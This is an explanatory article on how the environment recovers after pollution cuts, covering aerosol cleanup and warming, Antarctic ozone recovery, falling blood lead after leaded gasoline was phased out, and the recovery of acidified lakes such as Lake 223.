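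Samset, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *East Asian aerosol cleanup has likely contributed to the recent acceleration*, estimated how much warming the cleanup exposed. They ran eight climate models ten times each under two scenarios. In one, air-quality policy stayed weak everywhere. The other differed only in that East Asia cut its particle pollution sharply, so any consistent difference in temperature came from the cleanup. The repeated runs helped separate a small effect from the natural variation between years.

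On average, the models warmed by an extra 0.07 °C, with a standard deviation of 0.05 °C. One warmed by 0.15 °C and another cooled slightly. Samset and colleagues attribute much of the difference to clouds over the North Pacific, which respond strongly to pollution drifting from China in some models and hardly at all in others.

The warming from the cuts averages 0.05 °C per decade over 2010 to 2023, give or take 0.04. The planet had been warming by about 0.18 °C per decade before 2010, and Samset and colleagues estimate that the rate has since risen by about 0.06, after filtering out natural swings. The central estimate would explain most of that acceleration, but the low end of the range would explain only a small part. They describe their estimate of the cuts' effect as an upper limit because it assumes that the climate has already responded in full. Over the same years, methane also rose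 faster than in the previous decade, and from 2020 new rules cut sulphur emissions from ships.

The cleanup exposed this warming because sulphate from burning coal leaves the air within days, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. Most of the temperature response to the loss of sulphate follows within about two years. Much of the cleanup at China's power stations came from scrubbers, which remove sulphur but let carbon dioxide through. Even closing a coal plant ends its cooling effect almost at once, while the carbon dioxide it has already released keeps warming the planet.

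East Asia now emits less than 10 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, about a quarter of the 2010 level. Because less is left to cut, Samset and colleagues expect the cuts' effect on the warming rate to fade, unless clouds turn out to be more sensitive to the last of the pollution than to the first.

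## Is the Antarctic ozone hole healing?

The Antarctic ozone hole is probably healing, but so slowly that the 2026 hole was still one of the ten largest on record. Chlorine and bromine over the continent have been declining since 2001. The amount of ozone they destroy each spring also depends on how cold the stratosphere gets, which varies a lot from year to year. The signs of healing are clearest in September, while the hole is opening, and researchers disagree about whether October shows healing too.

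### How the hole forms

Winds spread CFCs almost evenly around the world, but the worst ozone losses happen over Antarctica because of its winter. Over most of the world, chlorine that breaks free of a CFC molecule soon ends up in hydrogen chloride (HCl) or chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), two gases that do not destroy ozone. The Antarctic winter turns these gases back into reactive chlorine, which destroys ozone.

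During the polar night, the stratosphere loses heat and gets no sunlight to replace it. The polar vortex, a ring of strong winds, forms around the cold air and keeps out warmer air from farther north. Below about −78 °C, nitric acid and water condense into thin clouds, mostly between 15 and 25 kilometres up. HCl and ClONO₂ hardly react with each other in open air, but they do so quickly on the surfaces of these polar stratospheric clouds:

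HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The chlorine gas (Cl₂) escapes and the nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the cloud particles. Some particles grow heavy enough to sink, carrying their nitrogen with them. This prolongs the damage, because nitrogen dioxide would otherwise turn the chlorine back into chlorine nitrate.

Large ozone losses begin when the Sun returns in late August. Sunlight splits the chlorine gas into atoms, and each atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule to form chlorine monoxide (ClO). In the cycle that Rowland described, ClO must then meet a free oxygen atom before it can release its chlorine. Free oxygen atoms are scarce in weak polar sunlight, so over Antarctica two ClO molecules combine instead:

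ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂
Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → 2 Cl + O₂
2 Cl + 2 O₃ → 2 ClO + 2 O₂

Together the steps turn two ozone molecules into three ordinary oxygen molecules, and the chlorine is free to start again. (Bromine takes part in a similar cycle with ClO.)

Since the first step requires two ClO molecules to collide, its rate is proportional to the square of their concentration. If ClO falls by 10%, the step slows by 19%, because 0.9² is 0.81. But in most years enough chlorine remains to destroy nearly all the ozone between about 14 and 20 kilometres by early October. Later in the spring the air warms, the clouds evaporate and the vortex breaks up. Ozone-rich air from farther north then fills the hole, usually in November or December.

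The same chemistry destroys ozone over the Arctic, but the losses are rarely as deep. The Arctic's mountains and coastlines set off more of the large atmospheric waves that disturb the vortex, so its stratosphere is usually warmer. A strong Arctic vortex in January and February 2025 left ozone below average from Greenland to the Kamchatka Peninsula, as Kovac (2026) reports in *The hole in the ozone layer is healing, but extreme weather*.

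Rowland and Molina's theory did not predict a hole, because it covered reactions between gases and left out clouds. So when Farman and colleagues reported the hole in 1985, its cause was open to dispute. The atmospheric chemist Susan Solomon, then at NOAA, led expeditions to Antarctica in 1986 that quickly confirmed the role of CFCs, according to MIT News' *Study: The ozone hole is healing, thanks to global reduction of CFCs*.

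### Why September shows recovery first

Solomon and colleagues reported key signs of recovery in 2016. The hole seemed to be shrinking, especially in September.

September is a good month to look for the effect of declining chlorine because chlorine is still destroying ozone then, and slower destruction leaves more ozone at the end of the month. By mid-October, chlorine has usually destroyed almost all the ozone in the lower part of the layer, so a modest decline in chlorine makes little difference there. Winds and temperatures also affect ozone more in October and November than in September.

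The 2016 study left large uncertainties about how much of the shrinkage was due to the decline in ozone-depleting substances. Natural variation, such as El Niño or changes in the polar vortex, could have caused some of it.

A simple calculation shows why single averages take so long to settle the matter. Suppose that a month's average ozone varies randomly around its trend, with a standard deviation of σ. If someone fits a straight line to L years of data, the standard error of its slope is roughly

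σ√12 / L^(3/2)

With a standard deviation of 25 Dobson units and 22 years of data, the trend's standard error is 0.84 units a year, so a real recovery of 0.5 units a year would not be distinguishable from noise. That trend would reach twice its standard error after about 49 years of data.

### Matching the pattern of recovery

Wang, Solomon and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting the recovery of Antarctic ozone*, reduced this problem by looking at many months and heights together. They borrowed fingerprinting from climate research, where Klaus Hasselmann had used it to separate human influence from natural variation.

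The researchers simulated the atmosphere many times from different starting conditions. In one set of runs, neither greenhouse gases nor ozone-depleting substances increased, so any change in ozone came from natural variation. In a second set, only greenhouse gases rose, and in a third, only ozone-depleting substances declined. The third set gave the fingerprint, a map of how much ozone should recover in each month at each height.

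They then compared this map with satellite measurements of Antarctic ozone since 2005. In outline, let F(m,h) be the simulated change in month m at height h, and T(m,h) the observed trend. The match between them is

S = Σ F(m,h) T(m,h)

This sum is large when ozone has risen most in the months and at the heights where the models show the most recovery. Applying the same formula to the runs with only natural variation gives a range of values that could arise by chance. That range narrows as the record gets longer.

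The match grew clearer as the satellite record lengthened. It was strongest in 2018, when the team could say with 95% confidence that the decline in ozone-depleting substances was the main cause of the recovery. Natural variation alone would rarely produce such a close match.

This is much better evidence than a smaller hole in a few Septembers, because a run of warm winters would be unlikely to reproduce the whole pattern. The evidence depends on the models getting the pattern right, so it helps that Wang and colleagues used several models as well as repeated runs of one. They also found that ozone-depleting substances have made spring ozone more variable, which makes recovery harder to detect.

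The result concerns the beginning of recovery, defined as increases in ozone that fit the expected pattern. It does not mean the hole is close to disappearing. The match was strongest before a run of large holes from 2020 to 2022, which prompted the main objection.

### The dispute about October

*Potential drivers of the recent large Antarctic ozone holes* (Kessenich, Seppälä and Rodger, 2023) examined the whole spring and found less encouraging results. It fitted straight lines to total ozone south of 60°S from 2001 to 2022. Ozone rose slightly in September and declined in October and November, but none of the three trends was statistically significant.

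The trends were clearer at particular heights. Between about 20 and 37 kilometres up, October ozone nearest the pole fell by 26%, or roughly 30 Dobson units, from 2004 to 2022. Ozone increased higher up near the edge of the vortex, but by less than 2 Dobson units.

Chlorine was declining throughout this period, so Kessenich and colleagues looked for a cause in the movement of air. Each winter, air sinks into the vortex from the mesosphere, the layer above the stratosphere, and brings nitrogen oxides with it. They tracked this air by its carbon monoxide. In recent Octobers the air had tended to stay higher, and in years when it did, there was less nitrogen dioxide and less ozone below. The altitude of the carbon monoxide accounted statistically for 85% of the variation in October ozone.

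This fits the chemistry, because more chlorine stays reactive when there is less nitrogen dioxide. But the correlation does not establish the cause, since an unusually strong vortex might both change how the air sinks and independently destroy more ozone. Kessenich and colleagues write that the origin of the changes needs further study.

One reply is that the final years of a record strongly affect a fitted line. Suppose ozone had no long-term trend between 2004 and 2022, but was 30 units below normal in each of the last three years for temporary reasons. A straight line fitted to the whole period would still show a decline of about 23 units. Temporary causes are plausible, since other researchers link heavier ozone loss in the early springs of 2020 to 2022 to particles from wildfires and volcanoes. But Kessenich and colleagues point out that 2015 and 2018 also had very large holes, so the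 decline may not depend on the last three years alone.

Researchers also disagree about which years to include. Kessenich and colleagues left 2002 and 2019 out of their analysis of total ozone because sudden warming of the stratosphere had disrupted the hole in both years. Leaving them out probably affects the slope less than it might seem, because one year is near the start of the record and the other near the end. The choice is still debatable, because it drops two years in which unusual weather preserved ozone but keeps years in which smoke may have destroyed it.

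More recent measurements have not settled the dispute. Ozone in the middle and high southern latitudes was above normal in both 2024 and 2025, by up to 60 Dobson units in places in 2025, according to *State of the Climate in 2025* (2026). But the 2026 hole was large, so an October trend could look quite different depending on which of these years it ended in.

The timing of the hole is also less clear than summaries of the recovery suggest. In a statement from the UN's Ozone Secretariat (2025), Newman said that holes were forming later, breaking up earlier and tending to be smaller than in previous decades. Kessenich and colleagues also found that holes were forming later when they counted only areas below 130 Dobson units, but these deep holes were breaking up later too, although that trend was not statistically significant.

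The October results are a reason to doubt that recovery will be smooth, but they are only weak evidence that it has not begun, because the analysis did not try to separate the effect of chlorine from other influences on ozone. Kovac quotes Suzanne Paulson, a professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who says that the hole "certainly hasn't gotten worse in recent years" but has not shown major improvement either. She thinks it has been healing more slowly than scientists predicted.

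### The holes of 2025 and 2026

Scientists count an area as part of the hole when the ozone overhead falls below 220 Dobson units. They can measure the hole by its area, its lowest ozone value, or its mass deficit, which is the amount of ozone needed to bring the whole area up to 220 units. A hole of 20 million square kilometres that averages 80 units below the threshold has the same mass deficit as one of 25 million that averages 64 below.

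The European Union's Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service measured the areas of the 2025 and 2026 ozone holes. Sustainability Online reported the 2025 results in *Smallest ozone hole in five years a positive sign, says Copernicus* and the 2026 results in *Antarctic ozone hole closes after reaching third-highest area on record* (2026).

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest area, million km² | 21.1 | 27.4 |
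| Mass deficit | Peak over a quarter below the 1990–2010 average | Mostly near average, with an above-average peak in mid-October |
| Date the hole closed | 1 December | 5 December |

The ozone hole's largest area grew by 30% in a year, while equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC), a measure of ozone-depleting chlorine and bromine, has been falling over Antarctica by only about 0.6% a year. Most of the difference in area must therefore come from the weather.

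In August and September 2026, the waves that normally rise from the lower atmosphere and disturb the vortex were especially weak. NOAA scientist Amy Butler said this kept the vortex's strongest winds several degrees of latitude farther from the South Pole. That left a larger area cold enough for rapid ozone loss.

The result was a wide but fairly shallow hole. It ranks seventh by its average area from 7 September to 13 October, which was 25 million square kilometres. By its largest single day, it ranks third in the Copernicus record, behind 2000 and 2015, so news reports could correctly give either rank. The lowest ozone value directly above NOAA's South Pole station was 105 Dobson units on 17 October, enough ozone to form a layer about a millimetre thick at ground-level temperature and pressure.

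Newman estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles (2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger at the chlorine levels of 2000, a difference of about 10% to 20% of its average area. Adding this to the peak of 27.1 million square kilometres that NOAA measured gives 29.7 to 32.3 million. The record, from September 2000, is about 30 million, so the weather of 2026 might have produced the largest hole ever observed if chlorine had not declined.

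The small hole of 2025 was also a poor measure of recovery. WMO ranks it as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, and its October mass deficits were well below the 1990–2010 range. But ozone loss began relatively early that year, in late August, and was fastest at the start of September. The 2026 hole also opened early, passing 15 million square kilometres sooner than average, according to Down To Earth's *Ozone hole reaches notable threshold early again as area increases above average* (2026). Newman and others cite a trend towards later holes as evidence of healing. Both years depart from that trend, which is a good reason to judge it over decades.

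### When will the ozone return?

If current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 in the rest of the world, according to the 2022 scientific assessment reported by WMO. The 2026 edition updates the trends in ozone and in the gases that destroy it. In November 2026, after the large hole, NOAA and NASA scientists said the ozone layer was still on track to recover later this century.

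The first spring without a hole may come much earlier. Solomon told MIT News that there might be one by about 2035. That would probably take favourable weather as well as less chlorine, and the hole could return the following spring.

Ozone and EESC, the combined measure of chlorine and bromine, have different projected recovery dates. For the middle latitudes, the 2022 assessment projected that EESC would return to its 1980 level in 2066 and expected ozone to recover around 2040. The date for ozone over Antarctica is also 2066, a coincidence that makes it easy to confuse with the EESC date.

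EESC over Antarctica will take even longer to return to its 1980 level. At its average rate of decline from 2001 to 2024, it would get there in the early 2080s, but the decline will probably slow as long-lived gases make up a growing share of what remains.

Ozone can return to its 1980 level before chlorine does, partly because carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere. In the upper stratosphere, the ordinary reactions that destroy ozone run more slowly in colder air. Over the poles, however, cooling can also encourage the clouds that help destroy ozone. If ozone returns to its 1980 level in 2040, the extra chlorine could therefore still be present and doing damage.

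Press reports often confuse the dates for ozone recovery with those for equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that leaks of feedstock chemicals could delay recovery at middle latitudes by 7 years, to about 2073. It then gives the ozone dates of 2066, 2045 and 2040 as the earlier expectation. But the ozone date for middle latitudes is 2040, which would make the delay 33 years. The figures make sense if the 7 years are added to the EESC date of 2066. The passage that Down To Earth quotes from Reimann and colleagues also describes this as a delay to the recovery of the "ozone layer", so the confusion did not begin with journalists.

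### Why the chlorine date moved from 2049 to 2066

The 2006 assessment projected that EESC would return to its 1980 level in 2049, 17 years earlier than the date projected in the 2022 edition. Lickley and her colleagues compared the two projections to find out why they differed, and the University of Maryland describes their results.

Part of the delay came from revised estimates of residence times, past emissions and the damage each gas does to ozone. Such revisions can move the projected date by years even without additional emissions.

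The rest came from emissions that the 2006 assessment had not anticipated. Some leaked from banks and feedstocks, and some came from unreported production of CFC-11 and carbon tetrachloride, an older solvent and chemical ingredient. Lickley said cheating had played only a minor role in further ozone depletion, so most of the unexpected emissions were probably legal.

The date when equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine (EESC) returns to its 1980 level is sensitive to small extra amounts because EESC declines so slowly. The delay is roughly the unexpected amount still in the stratosphere near the end of the recovery, divided by the yearly decline in EESC at that time. If EESC were falling by 10 parts per trillion a year as it approached the 1980 level, an extra 100 parts per trillion, less than 3% of the present level over Antarctica, would delay its return by ten years.

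A chlorine budget does not capture all the uncertainty in the ozone recovery dates. Kessenich and colleagues cite evidence that wildfire smoke can release reactive chlorine in the stratosphere and may delay the hole's recovery. Governments would also change the dates if they carried out proposals to cool the climate by injecting reflective particles into the stratosphere.

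## How far did blood lead fall after leaded gasoline?

Lead in the blood of young American children has fallen by about 96% since the late 1970s, while chlorine and bromine over Antarctica are down 14% from their peak. *Update of the Blood Lead Reference Value*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, gives the average for ages 1 to 5 as 15.2 µg/dL in 1976–1980 and 0.83 in 2011–2016. By 2021–2023 it was 0.53. Most of the drop came by the early 1990s, while refiners were taking lead out of gasoline. That change probably explains most of the early drop, but less of the decline since.

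### From exhaust to blood

Gasoline produced about 90% of the lead that entered the air in the 1970s. This lead left the exhaust pipe mostly as particles less than a micrometre across, small enough to reach deep into the lungs, where the body absorbs lead readily. Much of the rest settled on streets, soil and floors. At city homes, front-yard soil held two to three times as much lead as back-yard soil, as one would expect if the lead came from traffic. Children picked up the dust on their hands and swallowed it. They may absorb four to five times as much of a swallowed dose as adults do, according to the World Health Organization's fact sheet *Lead poisoning* (2026).

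Half the lead in a person's blood leaves in about 30 days. If intake drops, blood lead settles near a lower level within months, although bone stores some lead and releases it over years. The pace of the recovery therefore depended mainly on how quickly governments removed the source.

### The American phase-down

In January 1973, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered that one unleaded grade of gasoline be on general sale by July 1974, because new cars from 1975 would have catalytic converters, which clean exhaust but are destroyed by lead. That November, it told refiners to reduce lead in all their gasoline, this time to protect health. EPA (1973) called paint a primary source of childhood lead poisoning, but chose gasoline as a significant source "which can be readily controlled". It estimated the cost at less than a tenth of a cent per gallon.

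Makers of lead additives challenged the rules in court. A panel of appeals judges ruled for them in 1975, partly because the agency had not adequately shown that car exhaust contributed much to lead in people's blood (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975). The full court upheld the rules in March 1976 (Environmental Law Reporter, *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA*, 1976). The national survey that later supplied the best evidence on exhaust's contribution had begun taking blood only the month before.

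| From | Limit on lead, grams per gallon |
|---|---|
| 1973 | No limit yet, typical content 2–3 |
| October 1980 | 0.5, averaged over leaded and unleaded gasoline (large refineries) |
| 1982 | 1.10 in leaded gasoline |
| July 1985 | 0.50 in leaded gasoline |
| January 1986 | 0.10 in leaded gasoline |
| January 1996 | Leaded gasoline banned for road use |

The 1982 limit was stricter than the one before it, though it looks looser. The earlier rule limited the average lead across all gasoline, so a refinery that made half its gasoline unleaded could put 1.0 gram in each leaded gallon, and one that made 60% unleaded could put in 1.25 grams. Refineries could therefore sell more unleaded fuel without reducing the total lead they used. The 1982 limit applied to leaded gallons alone, so the total lead allowed fell as unleaded fuel replaced leaded.

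Even so, lead use fell more slowly than EPA had forecast. About 16% of the vehicles that needed unleaded gasoline were running on leaded, and EPA (1985) raised its projection for 1988 from 21.4 billion grams of lead to 35.7 billion. It responded by cutting the limit by 90% within a year. The oil and additive industries tried to reverse the phase-down in 1978, 1982 and 1985, according to the campaign group Environmental Defense Fund (2011). EPA (1996) reported that by 1995 leaded fuel made up 0.6% of gasoline sales and annual lead use had dropped from about 200,000 tons to under 2,000. The ban on road use therefore affected only the small amount that remained.

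### What the national survey found

The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES) takes blood from people in a nationally representative sample of US households. Between 1976 and 1980, their average blood lead fell by about 37%, from about 16 µg/dL to just under 10. Over the same years, the amount of lead used in gasoline fell from 105,000 tons per half-year to 50,000. Annest and colleagues, who published the trend in 1983, concluded that the decline in gasoline lead was the only reasonable explanation.

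*The Decline in Blood Lead Levels in the United States* (Pirkle, Brody and colleagues, 1994) reported that average blood lead among people aged 1 to 74 fell 78%, from 12.8 µg/dL for 1976–1980 as a whole to 2.8 µg/dL in the next national round, in 1988–1991. The samples included 9,832 and 12,119 people, respectively. Among children aged 1 to 5, the share at or above 10 µg/dL fell from 88.2% to 8.9%, according to CDC's *Blood Lead Levels*. Levels fell in every group the researchers examined, but exposure remained unequal. About 35% of poor Black children in central cities were still at or above 10 µg/dL, compared with 5% of white children who were not poor and lived outside central cities.

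A federal table, *Lead in the blood of children*, continues the record for ages 1 to 5. The 95th percentile is the blood lead level that 5% of children exceed.

| Survey years | Median, µg/dL | 95th percentile, µg/dL | Share at 3.5 µg/dL or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1980 | 15.0 | 29.0 | not available |
| 1988–1994 | 3.0 | 10.8 | 43.0% |
| 1999–2002 | 1.9 | 6.3 | 18.5% |
| 2003–2006 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 10.4% |
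| 2007–2010 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 6.1% |
| 2013–2016 | 0.7 | 2.5 | 2.2% |
| 2017–March 2020 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 1.4% |

By 2017–2020, a child at the 95th percentile had less lead in the blood than the typical child of the early 1990s. The median fell by 14.4 µg/dL in total, with 12 µg/dL of that drop coming between the first two surveys. It then fell by another factor of five after almost all the lead had gone from gasoline. Children under six in 2017 had never lived with leaded road fuel, so their low levels cannot be explained by their own bones slowly losing stored lead. The more likely reasons are that their surroundings became cleaner, as old dust dispersed and new housing replaced old, and that their mothers passed on less lead in pregnancy.

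The average of 0.53 µg/dL for 2021–2023 comes from only 301 children. It was 0.58 for Black children and 0.51 for white children, whereas the gap in the late 1970s was 6.5 µg/dL. The University of Pennsylvania describes this as an apparent end to the racial disparity at the national level. *Eliminating Disparities in Children's Lead Exposure* (Brown, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compared the national figures with records from seven states and found that racial and geographic disparities persisted in those states. A sample of 301 is too small to include many highly exposed children, so the state records are the better guide to who is still at risk.

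Blood surveys go back only to the 1970s, but hair can show earlier exposure. Researchers in Utah collected hair from 48 people, including locks kept in family scrapbooks for up to a century. Lead in the samples fell from as much as 100 parts per million to 10 by 1990 and below 1 in 2024, according to the University of Utah's *Banning lead in gas worked. The proof is in our hair*. That title overstates the evidence, because most of Utah's smelters, which also released lead, had shut by the 1970s, just as the gasoline rules began. Hair also gathers lead on its surface, so it reflects lead in a person's surroundings more than lead in their blood. The smelter closures don't explain the tenfold drop after 1990 well, but leaded gasoline was almost gone by then too.

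### Was it really the gasoline?

Any other explanation for the fall in blood lead had to involve something that declined on the same schedule as gasoline lead. Industry critics of the studies proposed three main alternatives: children might have been eating less old paint, food might have contained less lead, or the survey might have visited the dirtier cities first. Schwartz, Pitcher and colleagues (1985) tested all three in *Costs and Benefits of Reducing Lead in Gasoline*. They worked for EPA, which was about to tighten the limit on lead in gasoline, but much of their evidence came from outside the agency.

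Their basic model was a straight line,

blood lead = b + 2.14 G

where G is the lead used in gasoline, in hundreds of tonnes a day, and b stands for everything else. A separate set of measurements, from Black children screened in Chicago, gave a slope of 2.08 when scaled to the whole country. This allows a rough test. National use fell by 55,000 tons per half-year, or about 300 tons a day, so the Chicago slope predicts a fall of about 6 µg/dL. The national survey found a fall of just over 6.

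Two quantities that both decline for four years will correlate even if they are unrelated, so the month-to-month timing is more informative. Lead in gasoline sold in the month of a blood test had on average only 15 days to reach the person. Lead sold a month earlier had time to arrive, and half of the lead from the month before that should already have left the blood. The regression closely matched this pattern. The previous month's gasoline predicted blood lead best, and gasoline sold two months before had half as large an effect. If gasoline had predicted blood lead only because both fell over time, all three months should have predicted it equally well. Blood lead also rose each summer, when people drove more, and the same slope between gasoline use and blood lead explained both that rise and the long decline.

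Lead paint does not explain the decline well. Adults don't usually eat paint, yet their blood lead levels fell by 37%, nearly as much as the 42% among children. Levels also fell in suburbs with newer housing, and programmes to remove lead paint had reached only about 50,000 of the 30 million homes that contained it. In Chicago, where inspectors checked over 80,000 homes, gasoline strongly predicted lead poisoning among children with no paint hazard at home. Schwartz and colleagues also describe the link as strong among children who did have a paint hazard at home, but that result was not statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.07).

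Changes in food don't explain the fall in blood lead in the 1970s, but they may explain part of it in the 1980s. In government surveys of typical diets, toddlers' daily lead intake rose from 30 micrograms in 1976 to 46 in 1979, while blood lead was falling. But between 1980 and 1990, the share of food and drink cans with lead solder fell from 47% to 0.9%. Pirkle and colleagues credit the removal of lead from cans as well as gasoline for the 78% fall in blood lead.

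The survey visited different places at different times, and that order could have produced a false trend. Schwartz and colleagues added a separate term for each identified location, so the slope depended largely on changes within the two months or so that the survey team spent at each one. This changed the slope by about 5%. Adding a general time trend weakened the effect of gasoline by 23%, although the trend itself was not statistically significant.

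An isotope experiment in Turin, Italy, provides evidence that does not depend on these regressions. The proportions of lead's stable isotopes differ from one ore to another, so researchers could trace the lead from gasoline by changing its isotopic mix, which they did in the late 1970s. The lead in the air changed quickly to match, and the lead in people's blood followed. At least a quarter of the lead in residents' blood, or 6 µg/dL, came from gasoline. The true share was probably higher, because the isotopic mix in their blood was still changing when the original lead came back into use. Schwartz and colleagues put gasoline's contribution in the United States at about 9 µg/dL, or 60% of the total. The percentages differ more than the amounts because people in Turin had more lead in their blood overall.

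Another isotope study, in Washington, D.C., found that at least 38% of the lead in children's blood still came from gasoline in 1983, after gasoline lead had halved since 1978. Doubling gasoline's part and leaving the other 62% unchanged gives its share before the cut:

(2 × 38) / (2 × 38 + 62) ≈ 55%

That is close to the 60% from the regressions. By the 1988–1991 survey, blood lead had fallen by 78%. If gasoline supplied 60% of people's lead, removing it would account for about three-quarters of that fall, with the rest due to reductions in lead from cans, plumbing and other sources. Gasoline's real share may be higher, because a model built on month-to-month changes doesn't count gasoline lead that reached people slowly through soil and food.

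### The exposure that remains

No country has sold leaded gasoline for road use since Algeria stopped in July 2021, 25 years after the American ban. The American ban exempted aircraft, racing cars, farm equipment and marine engines, and many small aircraft still burn leaded fuel. Research from Oregon State University found that leaded aviation fuel raises lead levels near regional airports (Environmental News Network, *Leaded Aviation Gas Drives Up Lead Levels Near Regional Airports*, August 2026).

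The lead that cars released is also still present in soil and dust. Lead is an element, so nothing in the ground breaks it down the way ultraviolet light breaks down CFCs. It becomes less dangerous only when people remove or cover it, or when rain and wind carry it elsewhere. CDC named urban soil and dust as one of the two main reservoirs of lead left in the United States by 1991, along with deteriorating paint in old houses. Lead from earlier decades also remains in Britain, where it could still be affecting hundreds of thousands of people, according to O Regan (2026), in *Revealed*.

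Lead paint and pipes are harder to deal with than leaded gasoline because they are spread among so many buildings. About 23 million American homes have hazards from old lead paint and the dust it sheds, and about 6.1 million lead pipes still connect buildings to water mains. These figures come from Egan and colleagues' 2021 study of American children, which Quest Diagnostics (2021) quotes. Some countries are still adding to the problem, and as of January 2024, only 48% of all countries had legally binding controls on lead paint.

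Most lead used today goes into vehicle batteries. Dust from breaking up and melting old batteries without safeguards has caused mass poisonings and killed young children. WHO's *International Lead Poisoning Prevention Week* (2026) lists ceramic glazes, cosmetics such as kohl and sindoor, and contaminated spices as other sources of lead.

Over 800 million children have unsafe levels of lead in their blood, according to WHO's latest estimate, reported in October (Shetty, 2026, *Over 800 Million Children Have Unsafe Lead Levels In Their Blood*). The cut-off is probably 5 µg/dL, the level at which WHO advises doctors to find the source and stop the exposure. No level is known to be safe, and some of the damage to children's brains is permanent. Lead clears from the blood within months, so leaded road fuel burned in the past can contribute to today's total only through lead left in soil, dust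 and bone. WHO's *Technical package on lead poisoning prevention* (2026) reports that blood lead levels are three times as high in children in low- and middle-income countries as in children in wealthy countries.

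## Did acidified lakes recover?

Most lakes damaged by acid rain are less acidic than they were in the 1980s, but many have not regained their old chemistry. Fish and plankton have generally returned after the chemistry improved, and in some lakes they have not returned at all. Sulphur dioxide leaves the air within days, so the delay comes from the surrounding soil and the loss of species from the lakes.

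### How acid rain kills fish

The sulphuric and nitric acids in acid rain release sulphate, nitrate and hydrogen ions, and the hydrogen ions make water acidic. Soil particles hold base cations (calcium, magnesium, sodium and potassium). When acid rain soaks into the ground, hydrogen ions replace some of these, and the displaced calcium and magnesium wash into the lake with the sulphate. The soil keeps much of the acidity, which protects the lake for a while. As the soil loses calcium, the water carries more acid and more dissolved aluminium, which damages fish gills.

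A lake's acid-neutralising capacity (ANC) is its ability to neutralise strong acids. Chemists can calculate it from the dissolved ions:

ANC = (Ca + Mg + Na + K) − (SO₄ + NO₃ + Cl)

Each term is in microequivalents per litre (µeq/L), a unit of electric charge per volume. EPA's *Progress Report* (2024) treats an ANC above 50 µeq/L as enough to support a moderately healthy aquatic community, or above 20 µeq/L in some waters, depending on their natural acidity.

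A large drop in sulphate may help a lake only a little, because weaker acid also washes less calcium, a base cation, out of the soil. Suppose that base cations and acid ions both stand at 150 µeq/L, so the formula gives an ANC of zero. If sulphate then falls by 60 and base cations stay the same, ANC rises to 60. If base cations also fall by 45, ANC reaches only 15, which is still below the lower threshold.

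### How Europe and the United States cut sulphur

In 1967 the Swedish scientist Svante Odén linked the falling pH of rain and lakes to Europe's sulphur emissions. Officials at the OECD, a group of industrial countries, thought sulphur dioxide was a local problem that taller chimneys would solve. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) recounts that Sweden's delegate persuaded them otherwise by pointing out that radioactivity from Chinese bomb tests had crossed continents. An 11-country study confirmed in 1977 that sulphur also travelled long distances, and a convention on cross-border air pollution followed two years later.

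The convention's first sulphur protocol, signed in 1985, set every party the same target, a 30% cut in sulphur emissions between 1980 and 1993. The second, in 1994, based national limits on the sensitivity of lakes and forests. Scientists mapped each area's critical load, the most acid it could receive without expected harm, and used a computer model to look for the cheapest set of national limits that would bring deposition closer to those loads. A third protocol, in 1999, also covered nitrogen oxides and ammonia.

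Sulphur oxide emissions in the 27 EU countries fell by 95% between 1990 and 2024, according to the European Environment Agency's *European Union emission inventory report 1990-2024* (2026). From 2005 to 2024 they fell from 7.1 million tonnes to 1.0 million, an 86% cut that exceeded the 59% the protocol required. Not all of the decline was due to the treaties. Several eastern European governments signed the 1985 protocol and then did little, and their emissions fell substantially only when communist rule and much of their industry collapsed around 1990.

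The United States chose emissions trading to cut sulphur dioxide from power plants. Under the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act, the government capped total emissions and issued allowances, each good for one ton. A plant that could cut emissions cheaply, by fitting a scrubber or burning low-sulphur coal, could sell its spare allowances to one that couldn't. The plants in the programme emitted 647,000 tons in 2023, 96% less than in 1990, according to EPA. The cap is 8.95 million tons, so it can't explain the later decline below that level. Stricter regional rules and the switch from coal to natural gas probably explain more of it.

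Power-plant emissions fell by another 7% in 2024, according to EPA's *Latest Emission Comparisons & Pollution Controls*. Reilly (2026) reports in *Air pollution spikes as Trump doubles down on coal power* that coal plants' emissions then rose by 18%, from about 597,000 tons in 2024 to 705,000 in 2025. One Texas plant accounts for about 12,500 tons of the increase, which its owner blames on a broken monitor. Without that plant's increase, the rise would still be 16%. Coal plants also generated 13% more electricity in 2025, partly to meet demand from new data centres. The 1990 cap doesn't prevent such a rise, because emissions are less than a tenth of what it allows.

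### Lake 223

In 1976 researchers began adding sulphuric acid to Lake 223, in Ontario's Experimental Lakes Area. They lowered its pH from about 6.7 to 5.1 by 1981, and from 1983 let it rise in stages until it was back to normal in 1996. Because they put the acid straight into the water, the soil around the lake kept its calcium, so the experiment shows how long species take to return when depleted soil doesn't slow the water's chemical recovery.

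Fathead minnows disappeared from the lake at about pH 5.9, slimy sculpin and the freshwater shrimp *Mysis* between 5.9 and 5.6, and crayfish at about 5.6. The shrimp population fell from an estimated 6.7 million in August 1978 to none detected by October 1979. Lake trout survived the acid but ran short of prey, and no fish species was producing young that survived.

IISD, which runs the site, reports that the water chemistry, including sulphate, has returned to its earlier state. The surviving fish began to breed successfully again as the pH rose, according to *Recovery of fish populations in Lake 223 from experimental acidification*, and fathead minnows recolonised the lake, though sculpin took longer. In *Impacts of Mysis diluviana extirpation on a whole lake ecosystem*, Milling (2020) reports that every lost species had come back except *Mysis*.

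*Mysis* still lived in Lake 224, which drains into Lake 223 through a small stream. But the shrimp spend the summer in deep, cold water, so probably few ever reach the outlet.

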